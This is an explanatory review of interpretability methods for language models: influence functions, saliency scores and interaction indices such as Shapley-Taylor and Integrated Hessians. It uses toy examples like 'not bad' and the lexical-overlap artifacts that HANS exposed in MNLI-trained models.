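# Detecting Word Interactions Behind Language Model Predictions with Influence Functions and Feature Attribution

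## Word interactions, data artifacts and two families of explanation

Language models that classify text return a score for each possible label, but the score does not show which words produced it or which training examples led the model to treat those words as it does. Researchers have developed two families of methods to recover this information for a single prediction. Feature attribution scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output, and instance attribution does the same for each training example. The best-known form of instance attribution is the influence function, which estimates how the prediction would change if one training example had carried more or less weight.

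Words often affect a model's prediction in combination, which complicates both families of explanation. For example, "bad" lowers a film review's score, but "not bad" raises it. When a model compares two sentences, its answer may depend on whether they share words, regardless of which words they are. A method that scores each word separately can miss or misdescribe such combinations, and some of the best-documented errors of language models come from them.

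### "Not bad"

A hypothetical sentiment model gives a positive output for praise and a negative output for complaint. Its four possible inputs are the empty string, "not", "bad" and "not bad".

| | without "bad" | with "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| without "not" | 0 | −0.8 |
| with "not" | −0.2 | +0.6 |

If the two words acted separately, "not bad" would score −0.2 − 0.8 = −1.0. The model gives it +0.6, which is 1.6 higher. This gap is measured by a second difference, which is the output for both words, minus the output for each word alone, plus the output for neither.

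0.6 − (−0.2) − (−0.8) + 0 = 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.6

The name fits because the quantity is a difference between two differences. Adding "bad" to an empty input lowers the output by 0.8, but adding it after "not" raises the output by 0.8, from −0.2 to +0.6, so the presence of "not" shifts the effect of "bad" by 1.6. The effect of "not" shifts by the same amount, from −0.2 on its own to +1.4 next to "bad". The 1.6 belongs to the pair, with no natural way to assign it to either word.

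This is a word interaction: a part of the output that depends on two or more words together and is not the sum of their separate effects. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, a survey of the subject, introduce the idea with a small regression:

f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₁x₂

Let x₁ be 1 when "not" is present and 0 when it is absent, and let x₂ do the same for "bad". The four outputs then give w₁ = −0.2, w₂ = −0.8 and w₃ = 1.6. The first two terms are main effects, the parts of each word's effect that do not depend on the other word, and the coefficient of the product is the second difference. Interactions need not be products. Tsang and colleagues give a general definition, in which a function contains an interaction among a set of features if it cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out one of those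 features. The function sin(x₁ + x₂) meets this definition even though it contains no product. The definition also covers interactions among three or more words, which always imply interactions among the smaller groups within them.

The toy model can leave a word out, but a real model usually needs something in the empty slot, such as a zero vector, a padding token or a sampled word. This stand-in is called the baseline, and the scores depend on which one the researcher picks.

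### Two tasks and a trap

Most research on this subject uses two tasks. The first is sentiment classification, usually on the SST-2 dataset. SST-2 derives from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which Socher, Perelygin and colleagues introduced in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (2013). The treebank contains 11,855 sentences, with sentiment labels on 215,154 phrases within them. Because it labels phrases as well as sentences, it records how sentiment changes as words combine. SST-2 keeps only the distinction between positive and negative, and *GLUE* (2018), a benchmark of nine English sentence-understanding tasks, helped make it standard. Except when negation is involved, sentiment is the easier task to explain word by word, because a single word often reveals the label.

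The other task is natural language inference. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (if the first is true, so is the second), contradicts it, or does neither. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) released the MNLI dataset in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. It has 433,000 such pairs in ten genres, from government reports to telephone calls. They took the premises from existing texts and paid crowd workers to write three hypotheses for each, one definitely correct, one possibly correct and one definitely incorrect. For the premise "Met my first girlfriend that way", one worker's incorrect sentence was "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later."

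Collecting data that way leaves patterns in the wording. Someone who needs a true sentence quickly will reuse the premise's words, and someone who needs a false one will add "didn't". In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 MNLI training pairs that support the rule "answer entailment if all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise", and 261 that contradict it. A model may learn little even from those 261, because 133 of them have a negation only in the premise, and the model can handle these with a separate rule about negation.

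McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS to find out whether models had learned the overlap rule. Every hypothesis in it consists of words from its premise, but half of the pairs are not entailments. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, even though both premises contain all the words of the hypothesis. In other pairs, the hypothesis is a run of neighbouring words from the premise ("The senator near the lawyer danced" with "The lawyer danced") or a whole clause ("If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" with "The actor slept"). Thirty sentence templates yield 1,000 pairs each.

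The four models that McCoy and colleagues trained on MNLI answered "entailment" for almost every pair in HANS. When the correct answer was "non-entailment", their accuracy was mostly under 10%, while guessing would get 50%. BERT, then among the best language models, got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object. People made a different kind of error, since crowd workers were nearly as accurate on non-entailments as on entailments. They averaged 76%, and linguists reached 97%. Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data corrected most of the models' errors, which suggests that the errors came more from MNLI than from the models' capacity.

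BERT still does poorly on HANS. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) retrained it on MNLI and measured about 52% on HANS as a whole, compared with about 74% for RoBERTa, a similar model with more thorough pretraining. Word overlap mostly doesn't mislead large language models that answer from a prompt. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), GPT-4 scored 96.7% and 100.0% on two sets of overlap pairs, though only 54.3% on a set built around negation, compared with 85.6% on ordinary pairs. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted all the nouns from MNLI and found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Large 3 kept between 36% and 56% of their above-chance performance. Some of that performance may be legitimate, since verbs and negations remain, and some may come from memorised test items. Either way, a correct label on MNLI is weak evidence that a model compared the meanings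 of the two sentences.

### Artifacts

The overlap rule works in MNLI but is not a valid rule of inference. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defines artifacts in a way that covers such cases. Let f(x) be 1 if an input x has some property and 0 if it does not. Let D be the distribution of the training examples, and D* the distribution that represents the task people want done. Then f is an artifact if f(x) correlates with the label in D but not in D*.

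The second condition matters as much as the first. "Dreadful" correlates with negative labels in any collection of film reviews, but it would also do so in D*, because people use such words to express what the task measures. Nobody can draw samples from D*, so Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest imagining well-trained experts who label examples from wherever the model will be used. In practice, calling something an artifact therefore involves a judgement about what the task is.

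A correlation between a pattern and a label is not enough to show that a model relies on the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava used a language model to propose surface patterns in MNLI, kept those that correlated with a label, and then edited each pattern out of real examples while preserving their meaning. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, had an odds ratio of 10 with its label, a very strong association. Removing it made no reliable difference to BERT or RoBERTa. Of the ten patterns tested this way, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Counting words in the data cannot show which patterns a model relies on, which is the main reason to examine its predictions as well.

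To measure how much artifacts can contribute, researchers hide the premise from the model. The task makes no sense without it, so accuracy should fall to chance. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, did this on SNLI, an older inference dataset with image captions as premises. A small model, ELECTRA-Small, reached 89.4% accuracy with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone, where chance is 33.3%. A model that never sees the premise can therefore achieve about half of the margin over chance. Román Jaimes concludes that accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% likely reflects spurious correlations. This is a little too strong, because the result only shows what a model could get from the hypothesis, and a model that sees both sentences may solve the same pairs properly.

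The clues are easy to find. The phrase "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in SNLI's training hypotheses, and the label is contradiction every time. The clues are stronger when language models write the hypotheses instead of crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three models the original SNLI instructions and trained BERT on the resulting hypotheses alone. Its accuracy was 86% to 96%, compared with 72% on the human-written hypotheses. When asked for a false sentence about a scene, GPT-4 wrote more than 10,000 times that people were swimming in a pool.

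Pezeshkpour and colleagues call "nobody" and "swimming" granular artifacts because each feature is a single token. Lexical overlap, the share of a hypothesis's words that also occur in its premise, is an abstract artifact, a pattern that doesn't depend on any particular token. It can also be a strong predictor of the label. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which presents an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, tests how well overlap alone predicts labels by assigning entailment to the highest overlap, contradiction to the middle and neutral to the lowest. This method earned an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 57% before filtering and 40% on the hard version of the filtered data.

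Overlap is a word interaction in the exact sense of the toy model. Suppose a model adds some amount c to its entailment score whenever "judge" occurs in both sentences. With "judge" in neither sentence the contribution is 0, with "judge" in only one of them it is still 0, and with "judge" in both it is c. The second difference is c − 0 − 0 + 0 = c, and both main effects are zero. All of the effect sits in the pair. A stricter rule, which fires only when every word of the hypothesis has a match, ties all those words into one larger interaction. Statistics on single words cannot detect either rule, because "judge" by itself need not favour any label. (Some abstract patterns are simpler. A model that adds a constant for every word in the hypothesis responds to its length with no interaction at all.)

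### What each family returns

Feature attribution methods score parts of the input. Most give each word a saliency score and display the scores as a heat map. Others give an interaction score to a pair or larger group of words. Instance attribution returns a list of training examples ranked by their importance to the prediction. A positive influence score means that the model would be less confident in this prediction if it had been trained without that example, and a negative score means that it would be more confident.

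A HANS pair that Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) analysed in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* shows the difference. The premise is "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis is "The secretary encouraged the manager". A saliency map highlights some of the words in this pair. The influence function instead returned MNLI training pairs unrelated to managers, including one whose premise and hypothesis are both "Because you're having fun." The word overlap is obvious in that training pair, but a person still has to notice it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues point out that even a successful heat map of the test pair might just highlight everything, since every hypothesis word has a match in the premise. They therefore combine the two families by highlighting words inside the influential training examples, a method they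 call training-feature attribution.

The simplest saliency score that keeps track of direction is gradient times input. A model represents each word t as a vector of numbers, its embedding e(t). Let L be the loss for the label the model actually predicted, which is low when the model is confident, and let g(t) be the gradient of L with respect to e(t), the rate at which the loss changes as each number in the embedding changes. The score that Han and colleagues use is

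s(t) = −g(t) · e(t)

where the dot multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results. They then rescale the scores so that their absolute sizes add up to one. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, explain what the product approximates. If the loss were a straight line, setting the embedding to zero would change it by −g(t) · e(t). The score is thus a first-order estimate of how much the loss would rise without the word, with a zero vector as the baseline. A positive score marks a word that supports the prediction, and a negative score marks one that counts against it.

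Real models are nonlinear. Shrikumar and colleagues give a tiny two-feature network whose output is 0.1 at the actual input and 0.5 at the zero input, but whose gradient at the actual input is zero. Gradient times input would therefore assign no importance to either feature.

Interactions cause a different error, as the toy model shows. If x₁ and x₂ can take any value from 0 to 1 and we score the output directly, which removes the minus sign, the gradient at "not bad" is −0.2 + 1.6 = 1.4 for "not" and −0.8 + 1.6 = 0.8 for "bad". Both inputs equal 1, so these gradients are also the scores. They add up to 2.2, although the output is only 0.6, because each word's score includes the full 1.6 from the interaction. A heat map of these scores would mark "bad" as a positive word without showing that this holds only after "not".

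### Faithfulness and plausibility

Whether such a heat map is a good explanation depends on its purpose. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two standards that earlier work had often confused. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse the two, and give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about how the model reached its forecast, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

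Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures its plausibility. Measuring whether it helps them doesn't show that it reflects the model's computation either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights were unrelated to the model's computation.

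Han and colleagues call gradients locally faithful by construction, since a gradient measures how the loss responds to a very small change in a word. They add that this does not make the highlighted words plausible or useful to people. The guarantee also covers only very small changes. In the toy model, 0.8 is the correct answer for a small change to "bad", and it also matches the effect of deleting "bad" alone. But deleting both words changes the output by 0.6, while their scores sum to 2.2. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this kind of failure to an assumption behind heat maps in general, that different parts of the input contribute independently, which is not true of words that interact.

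Researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly, so they test explanations of it indirectly. A common test is to erase the highest-scoring words and check whether the prediction changes. Such tests rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, notes that their results can vary between tasks and models, and still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no method would ever be faithful on every input. They proposed asking instead how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

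## How interaction scores are defined and what they measure

To test whether an interaction score is faithful, we need to know what it is supposed to measure, and published methods differ on this. In the toy model, five of them give "not bad" scores of 0.6, 0.8 or 1.6. All three scores are calculated correctly, but they measure different quantities, so a reader who mistakes one for another can get the sign of an interaction wrong as well as its size.

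### What single-word scores lose

The Shapley value, from game theory, is a standard way to divide a payoff among players or an output among words. Words are added to an empty input one at a time, and a word's score is the change in output when it is added, averaged over all possible orders.

"Not bad" has two orders. If "not" enters first, it changes the output by −0.2, and "bad" then adds 0.8. If "bad" enters first, it changes the output by −0.8, and "not" then adds 1.4. The averages are

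"not": (−0.2 + 1.4) / 2 = 0.6

"bad": (0.8 − 0.8) / 2 = 0

These scores add up to the model's output of 0.6, whereas the gradient-times-input scores added up to 2.2. But the sentiment word, "bad", scores zero because its main effect of −0.8 cancels its half of the 1.6 interaction. On a heat map, it would look as if it had no effect on the output, although deleting it would change the output from 0.6 to −0.2.

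Integrated Gradients reaches the same scores by another route. It follows a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and averages the gradient along the way:

φᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The toy model is f = −0.2a − 0.8b + 1.6ab, where a stands for "not" and b for "bad". At point α on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient for "not" is −0.2 + 1.6α, which averages 0.6. The gradient for "bad" is −0.8 + 1.6α, which averages 0. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) derives the rule behind these averages. Integrated Gradients divides a product of features among them in proportion to their exponents, so x₁ and x₂ each receive half of the product x₁x₂.

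Cancellation can also give two different inputs the same single-word scores, so no display of those scores can tell the inputs apart. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2021) uses a small network that computes XOR, meaning that its output is high when exactly one of two features is on and low otherwise. With zeros as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives both features a score of 0 when both are off, which is reasonable because nothing differs from the baseline. It also gives both features 0 when both are on, because their interaction cancels the increase that each would have produced by itself.

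### The whole effect of a group

One remedy is to score groups of words. Let v(S) be the model's output when the input keeps only the words in a set S and baseline tokens fill the other slots. Let N be the full set of words. The simplest group score, which Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, call group ablation, removes two words i and j and records how far the output falls:

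Γᵢⱼ = v(N) − v(N without i and j)

For "not bad" this is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6.

Archipelago, a method that Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, introduced, works in the opposite direction. It starts from an input of baseline tokens and inserts the group I:

φ(I) = v(I) − v(∅)

This is also 0.6, because "not bad" contains no words outside the group. The two scores generally differ. If the group is just "bad", ablation gives 0.6 − (−0.2) = 0.8, since "not" still reverses it, while Archipelago's formula gives −0.8. Tsang and colleagues prefer blanking out the surrounding words because, in "not very bad", they want a score for "very bad" that "not" has not altered.

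Neither formula isolates an interaction. If the toy model added −0.2 for "not" and −0.8 for "bad", both formulas would give the pair −1.0, although the words would not interact. Archipelago therefore has a separate detection step. It computes the second difference for each pair twice, once with all the other words present and once with all of them replaced by the baseline, then squares both values and averages them. (For numerical features it also divides by the distance between input and baseline.) In the toy model the result is 1.6² = 2.56. Squaring discards the sign, but the second step supplies a signed score.

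Archipelago then merges pairs that overlap. If "not" interacts with "bad" and "bad" interacts with "film", the three words become one group. Since the final groups share no words and do not interact with each other, their scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. In a real network almost every pair interacts a little, so someone has to set a threshold for how strong an interaction must be to count. A low threshold could merge the whole sentence into one group.

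The whole effect of a group and its interaction can have opposite signs. Janizek and colleagues found that DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, predicted a negative label with confidence 0.9981 for "a bad movie" and 0.9984 for "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". The confidence was already close to 1, so each extra adjective contributed less than it would have alone, and the negative adjectives interacted positively. Suppose "bad" and "awful" each score −0.8 alone and −1.0 together. Their whole effect is −1.0, but their interaction, the second difference, is −1.0 + 0.8 + 0.8 = +0.6.

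Tsang and colleagues object that a positive score for "bad, awful" makes no sense to a reader, and say the pair should get a negative one, as it does under their formula. They argue that departure from additivity is a good way to detect an interaction but a poor way to attribute an output to it. Under an axiom they propose, Set Attribution, if a model is a sum of functions of separate groups, such as x₁x₂ + x₃, each group should receive the value of its own function. Janizek and colleagues reply that Archipelago's score is not an interaction value. They prove that the score equals a Shapley value for the group treated as a single player if the group does not interact with the words outside it.

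Both sides are right about the mathematics, so the choice of score depends on the question. The whole effect shows whether a phrase raised or lowered the prediction, while the second difference shows whether the model combined the words or only added their separate effects. Both scores equal c for the simple overlap rule about "judge", because that rule has no main effects.

### Second differences averaged over contexts

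In a longer input, the second difference for a pair depends on which other words are present. For a set T of other words it is

δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)

A pair in a twenty-word sentence has eighteen other words around it and so 2¹⁸ = 262,144 such values. Two indices from the Shapley family average them with different weights. Let n be the number of words in the input and t the number in T. The Shapley interaction index, in the general form that the game theorists Grabisch and Roubens gave it in 1999, is

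SII(i, j) = Σ_T [(n − t − 2)! t! / (n − 1)!] δᵢⱼ(T)

The sum runs over every set T that contains neither i nor j. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, proposed an alternative. Its second-order version, which scores single words and pairs, is

STI(i, j) = (2/n) Σ_T δᵢⱼ(T) / C(n − 1, t)

where C(n − 1, t) is the number of ways to choose t items from n − 1. A single word's score is its effect on an otherwise empty input, v(i) − v(∅). In the toy model the only possible T is the empty set, both weights are 1, and both indices give the pair 1.6. The Shapley-Taylor scores for "not" and "bad" are −0.2 and −0.8, so the three scores add up to 0.6.

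The Shapley interaction index gives every context size the same total weight, because it treats the pair as one player who joins the others in a random order. In a twenty-word sentence, the empty context and the context with all the other words present each get 1/19 of the weight, about 5%. The Shapley-Taylor index adds the two words separately and uses the words that precede both of them as the context, which favours small contexts. The empty context then gets 10% of the weight and the full context about 0.5%. A Shapley-Taylor score therefore mainly reflects how two words combine when most of the sentence is blanked out.

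Dhamdhere and colleagues arrive at their index from five axioms:

- Linearity: the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores.
- Dummy: a word that only ever adds a fixed amount receives that amount and has no interactions.
- Symmetry: relabelling the words does not change the scores.
- Efficiency: all the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅).
- Interaction distribution: an interaction among a group of words adds nothing to the scores of smaller subsets, except at the largest size that the index reports.

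They prove that no other index satisfies all five. The Shapley interaction index satisfies the first three but replaces efficiency with a recursive axiom. Under this axiom, a pair's score equals one word's Shapley value when the other word is always present, minus the first word's Shapley value when the other is always absent. The Shapley value of "not" is 1.4 with "bad" present and −0.2 with "bad" absent, so the pair's score is 1.4 − (−0.2) = 1.6.

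The Shapley interaction index's lack of efficiency shows up when three or more words interact. Dhamdhere and colleagues take a model with three features, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃. Its only interaction, of size c, involves all three features, but a second-order index can only report it through pairs. Shapley-Taylor gives each of the three pairs c/3, for a total of c. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, for a total of 3c/2. To make the full set of scores add up again, one can define a feature's main effect as its Shapley value minus half the sum of its pair scores, which gives 1 + c/3 − c/2 = 1 − c/6. (The paper gives 1 − c/3, which does not follow from its definition.) When c is greater than 6, a feature that adds 1 to the output on its own appears to have a negative main effect.

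Pair scores can clearly reveal an overlap artifact when the model rewards each matched word separately, but they can obscure one when the model requires every word to match. Suppose a model adds c to its entailment score only if all three words of a hypothesis also occur in the premise, each of them once, and a padding token never counts as a match. The rule depends on six tokens, three in each sentence, which form fifteen pairs. Shapley-Taylor gives every pair c/15, while the Shapley interaction index gives every pair c/5, for a total of 3c. The three pairs that consist of a word and its copy therefore score no higher than the other twelve. If the model instead adds c separately for each matched word, both indices give c to each of the three matched pairs and 0 to the rest.

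Dhamdhere and colleagues also consider a majority vote, which outputs 1 when at least half of the features are on. With three features, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3, while the Shapley interaction index gives each pair 0. They consider the zero a defect, because a majority vote consists entirely of interaction. The zero arises because the sign of each pair's interaction depends on the third feature. When the third feature is off, both of the others must be on for the output to be 1, and their second difference is +1. When it is on, either of the others is enough, and the second difference is −1. The Shapley interaction index weights the two cases equally, while Shapley-Taylor gives the first twice as much weight. An average over contexts can therefore hide a strong interaction whose sign depends on a third word, just as a single-word score can hide an effect that depends on a second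 word.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, offer a way to compare all of these methods. They split a model's output into a constant and one piece for every group of features, which they call the group's synergy. In the notation used here, the synergy of S is

Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

where |S| is the number of words in S. For a pair this is the second difference with all other words absent. A synergy is zero whenever any member of its group is at the baseline, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that, for a given baseline, only one such decomposition exists. The trouble is its size, since twenty words have over a million groups. Every shorter explanation has to put the larger synergies somewhere, and the methods differ in where. The Shapley value divides each synergy equally among the words in its group. Second-order Shapley-Taylor leaves the synergies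 of single words and pairs alone and spreads the larger ones equally over the pairs inside them.

### Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues propose Integrated Hessians, which uses gradients instead of deletions. Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score that is a smooth function of the input, so one can apply Integrated Gradients again to that score to measure how much each feature contributed to it.

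In the toy model, the Integrated Gradients score for "not", as a function of a and b, is −0.2a + 0.8ab. Applying the method again divides the product equally. "Bad" gets 0.4, which is its contribution to the score of "not", and "not" keeps −0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2. The score for "bad" is −0.8b + 0.8ab. Here "not" gets 0.4 and "bad" keeps −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4. The general formula for two different features is

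Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

The second derivatives of the output with respect to the input form a matrix called the input Hessian. In the toy model, the mixed derivative is 1.6 everywhere and the integral of αβ is 1/4, so their product is again 0.4. The self term Γᵢᵢ is the sum of a similar integral and one that involves the first derivative.

All the terms add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property that Janizek and colleagues call interaction completeness. In the toy model, 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.6. Each row adds up to that feature's Integrated Gradients score, so the matrix breaks down each score in the heat map. In the XOR network with both features on, the self terms are +5.48 and the cross terms are −5.48. Each row therefore adds up to 0, an uninformative Integrated Gradients score, but the matrix shows the terms that cancel. With both features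 off, every entry is 0.

The XOR network also shows why the method integrates along a path. A simpler score takes the second derivative at the input, but this network is flat at all four of its inputs, so that score would be zero. Integrating from the baseline to the input captures the curvature between them.

Janizek and colleagues read the self term as the feature's main effect after subtracting its interactions. This reading can be wrong. In the toy model, the main effects are −0.2 and −0.8 but the self terms are 0.2 and −0.4, so "not" appears to push the output up by itself when it actually pushes it down. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn trace the error to how Integrated Hessians divides a product x₁x₂, with half going to the pair and a quarter to each self term. This violates what they call the baseline test for interactions, which requires a pure interaction between two features to appear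 only in that pair's score. Their correction assigns the synergies of single features and pairs directly and uses Integrated Hessians only for what remains. In the toy model nothing remains, and the corrected scores are −0.2, −0.8 and 1.6.

| Method | "not" | "bad" | The pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.4 | 0.8 | no score |
| Shapley value or Integrated Gradients | 0.6 | 0 | no score |
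| Group ablation | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Archipelago | merged into the pair | merged into the pair | 0.6 |
| Shapley interaction index | −0.2 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | −0.2 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.8 (two terms of 0.4) |
| Corrected Integrated Hessians | −0.2 | −0.8 | 1.6 |

The single-word entries for the Shapley interaction index use the subtraction described above, since the index itself defines only interactions.

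Integrated Hessians needs second derivatives, and many networks have none to offer. Their activation function is ReLU, which returns max(0, x). A network built from ReLUs consists of flat pieces joined at sharp edges. Its second derivatives are zero on every piece and undefined at the edges, so the method would find no interactions in it, whatever the network had learned. Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth curve,

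SoftPlus_β(x) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx))

which approaches ReLU as β grows. The network needs no retraining, and its outputs barely change when β is large. A smaller β makes the integral easier to approximate, but the scores then describe a network that differs more from the original. DistilBERT does not need the replacement, because its activation function is already smooth.

A word's embedding has hundreds of numbers, so Janizek and colleagues compute scores for those numbers and add them up to get scores for words. A word's self term therefore includes interactions among the numbers of its own embedding, which is one more reason not to read it as a simple main effect. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, point out that the points on a straight line between a baseline embedding and a word's embedding do not correspond to text. For example,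 no word lies halfway between "bad" and a padding token. Gradients at such points may reveal little about how the model treats real sentences, so Sanyal and Ren bend the path of Integrated Gradients to pass close to actual words.

The same difficulty weakens an argument for gradient methods. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn compare scores for x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ when both inputs equal 2. The Shapley value assigns half of the output to each feature, while Integrated Gradients assigns 100/101 of it to x₁, which they consider much fairer. Their argument is convincing for inputs that can take any value between 0 and 2. But a word is either absent (0) or present (1), and the exponent makes no difference at those two values. For words, the extra information that Integrated Gradients uses therefore comes entirely from intermediate points that don't correspond to any text.

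### What stands in for a missing word

All of these scores depend on the baseline. Jumelet and Zuidema distinguish three main choices. A static baseline replaces each removed word with the same neutral token or a zero vector. An interventional baseline samples replacements while ignoring the remaining words, and averages the model's outputs. A conditional baseline samples replacements that fit the remaining words.

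Lu, Ma and Zhang (2023) illustrate the two ways of sampling replacements for removed words in *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions*, using the sentence "the issue of faith is not explored deeply". If only the first four words remain, independent sampling could produce "the issue of faith time changer may not". This is unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's output may be erratic. A language model that continues the sentence could produce "the issue of faith is not very important", which is fluent but contains "not", one of the words that the procedure was supposed to remove.

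Sampling changes the numbers even when it works as intended. Suppose a sampler in the toy model fills the first slot with a negation 10% of the time and the second with a negative adjective 25% of the time, independently, and that all other words count as blanks. The average output is −0.18 with neither original word, 0 with "not" alone and −0.66 with "bad" alone, while "not bad" still gives 0.6. The second difference is 0.6 − 0 + 0.66 − 0.18 = 1.08, compared with 1.6 under the static baseline. The whole effect of the pair rises from 0.6 to 0.78. The model hasn't changed, but the pair is now compared with typical text instead of an empty input.

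Conditional sampling can create an interaction in a model that has none. Suppose a model adds 0.1 for "Burkina" and 0.1 for "Faso", and each word almost never appears without the other. With both words present, the output is 0.2. If only one word remains, the sampler restores the other, and the output is still 0.2. With neither word, the output is close to 0. The second difference is therefore 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0 = −0.2. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, derive the general version for a linear model with two normally distributed features. Static and interventional baselines give an interaction of exactly zero, while a conditional baseline gives one that depends on the correlation between the features.

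The −0.2 correctly reflects that the second word adds no new information once the first is known. But this is a fact about the language, and it would mislead someone who wants to know what the network computes. Jumelet and Zuidema cite a causal argument for the interventional baseline, which is that removing a word is an intervention and should break the connection between that word and the rest. However, this produces the incoherent text that Lu and colleagues describe. The dilemma is serious for research on artifacts, because artifacts are themselves correlations in the data, and a conditional baseline mixes the data's correlations with the model's use of them.

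One compromise, which Janizek and colleagues call Expected Hessians, is to average interaction scores over many complete baselines drawn from the training set. This avoids relying on a single baseline that might not be neutral, but the scores then depend on the training texts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of single-feature methods, concludes that no attribution is free of such assumptions and that studies should report the ones they make. This applies even more to interactions, since a second difference uses outputs for three altered inputs, rather than the one used by a single deletion.

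### Phrases and hierarchies

An earlier line of work scored phrases instead of arbitrary pairs. Contextual decomposition, first built in 2018 for LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, splits the network's internal values into a part that comes from a chosen phrase and a part that comes from everything else, then carries both through to the output. Later work extended it to feed-forward and convolutional networks. Because contextual decomposition follows the network's internal steps, it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, and it needs new rules for each new architecture.

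Other methods arrange phrase scores in a tree. As Lu and colleagues describe them, agglomerative contextual decomposition starts from single words and repeatedly joins them into larger phrases, while HEDGE starts from the whole sentence and splits it where the interaction between neighbouring parts is weakest. A tree suits sentiment well because a reader can see the score change from negative to positive where "bad" joins "not". Because a phrase's score depends on the words around it, Sampling and Occlusion samples different surroundings and measures the effect of hiding the phrase in each.

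The extensions of contextual decomposition are less suited to natural language inference. Jumelet and Zuidema note that they allow interactions only within contiguous groups, but a word in the premise and its copy in the hypothesis are usually far apart. The smallest contiguous span containing both may include most of the input. Integrated Directional Gradients instead extends Integrated Gradients to groups. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of gradient methods, describes its output as importance scores for groups of words. The method therefore scores what a group contributes as a whole, as Archipelago does.

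### Directions, and attributions of attributions

All the pair scores so far are symmetric, so "not" interacts with "bad" exactly as much as "bad" interacts with "not". Lu and colleagues find this unsatisfying for language, where one word modifies another. Their asymmetric Shapley interaction value is meant to measure how much the presence of a word j changes the contribution of a word i, averaged over contexts. They draw the results as arrows between words. In a review with "not" and "funny", they expect the arrow from "funny" to "not" to be stronger than the reverse.

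For single words, though, their formula gives the same score in both directions. The change in i's contribution when j appears is the second difference δᵢⱼ(T), which stays the same when i and j are swapped, and the weights depend only on the number of words in the context. In the toy model, both directions score 0.8. Lu and colleagues estimate the averages from 500 random samples, so any difference between opposite arrows must come from the sampling or from code that departs from the printed formula.

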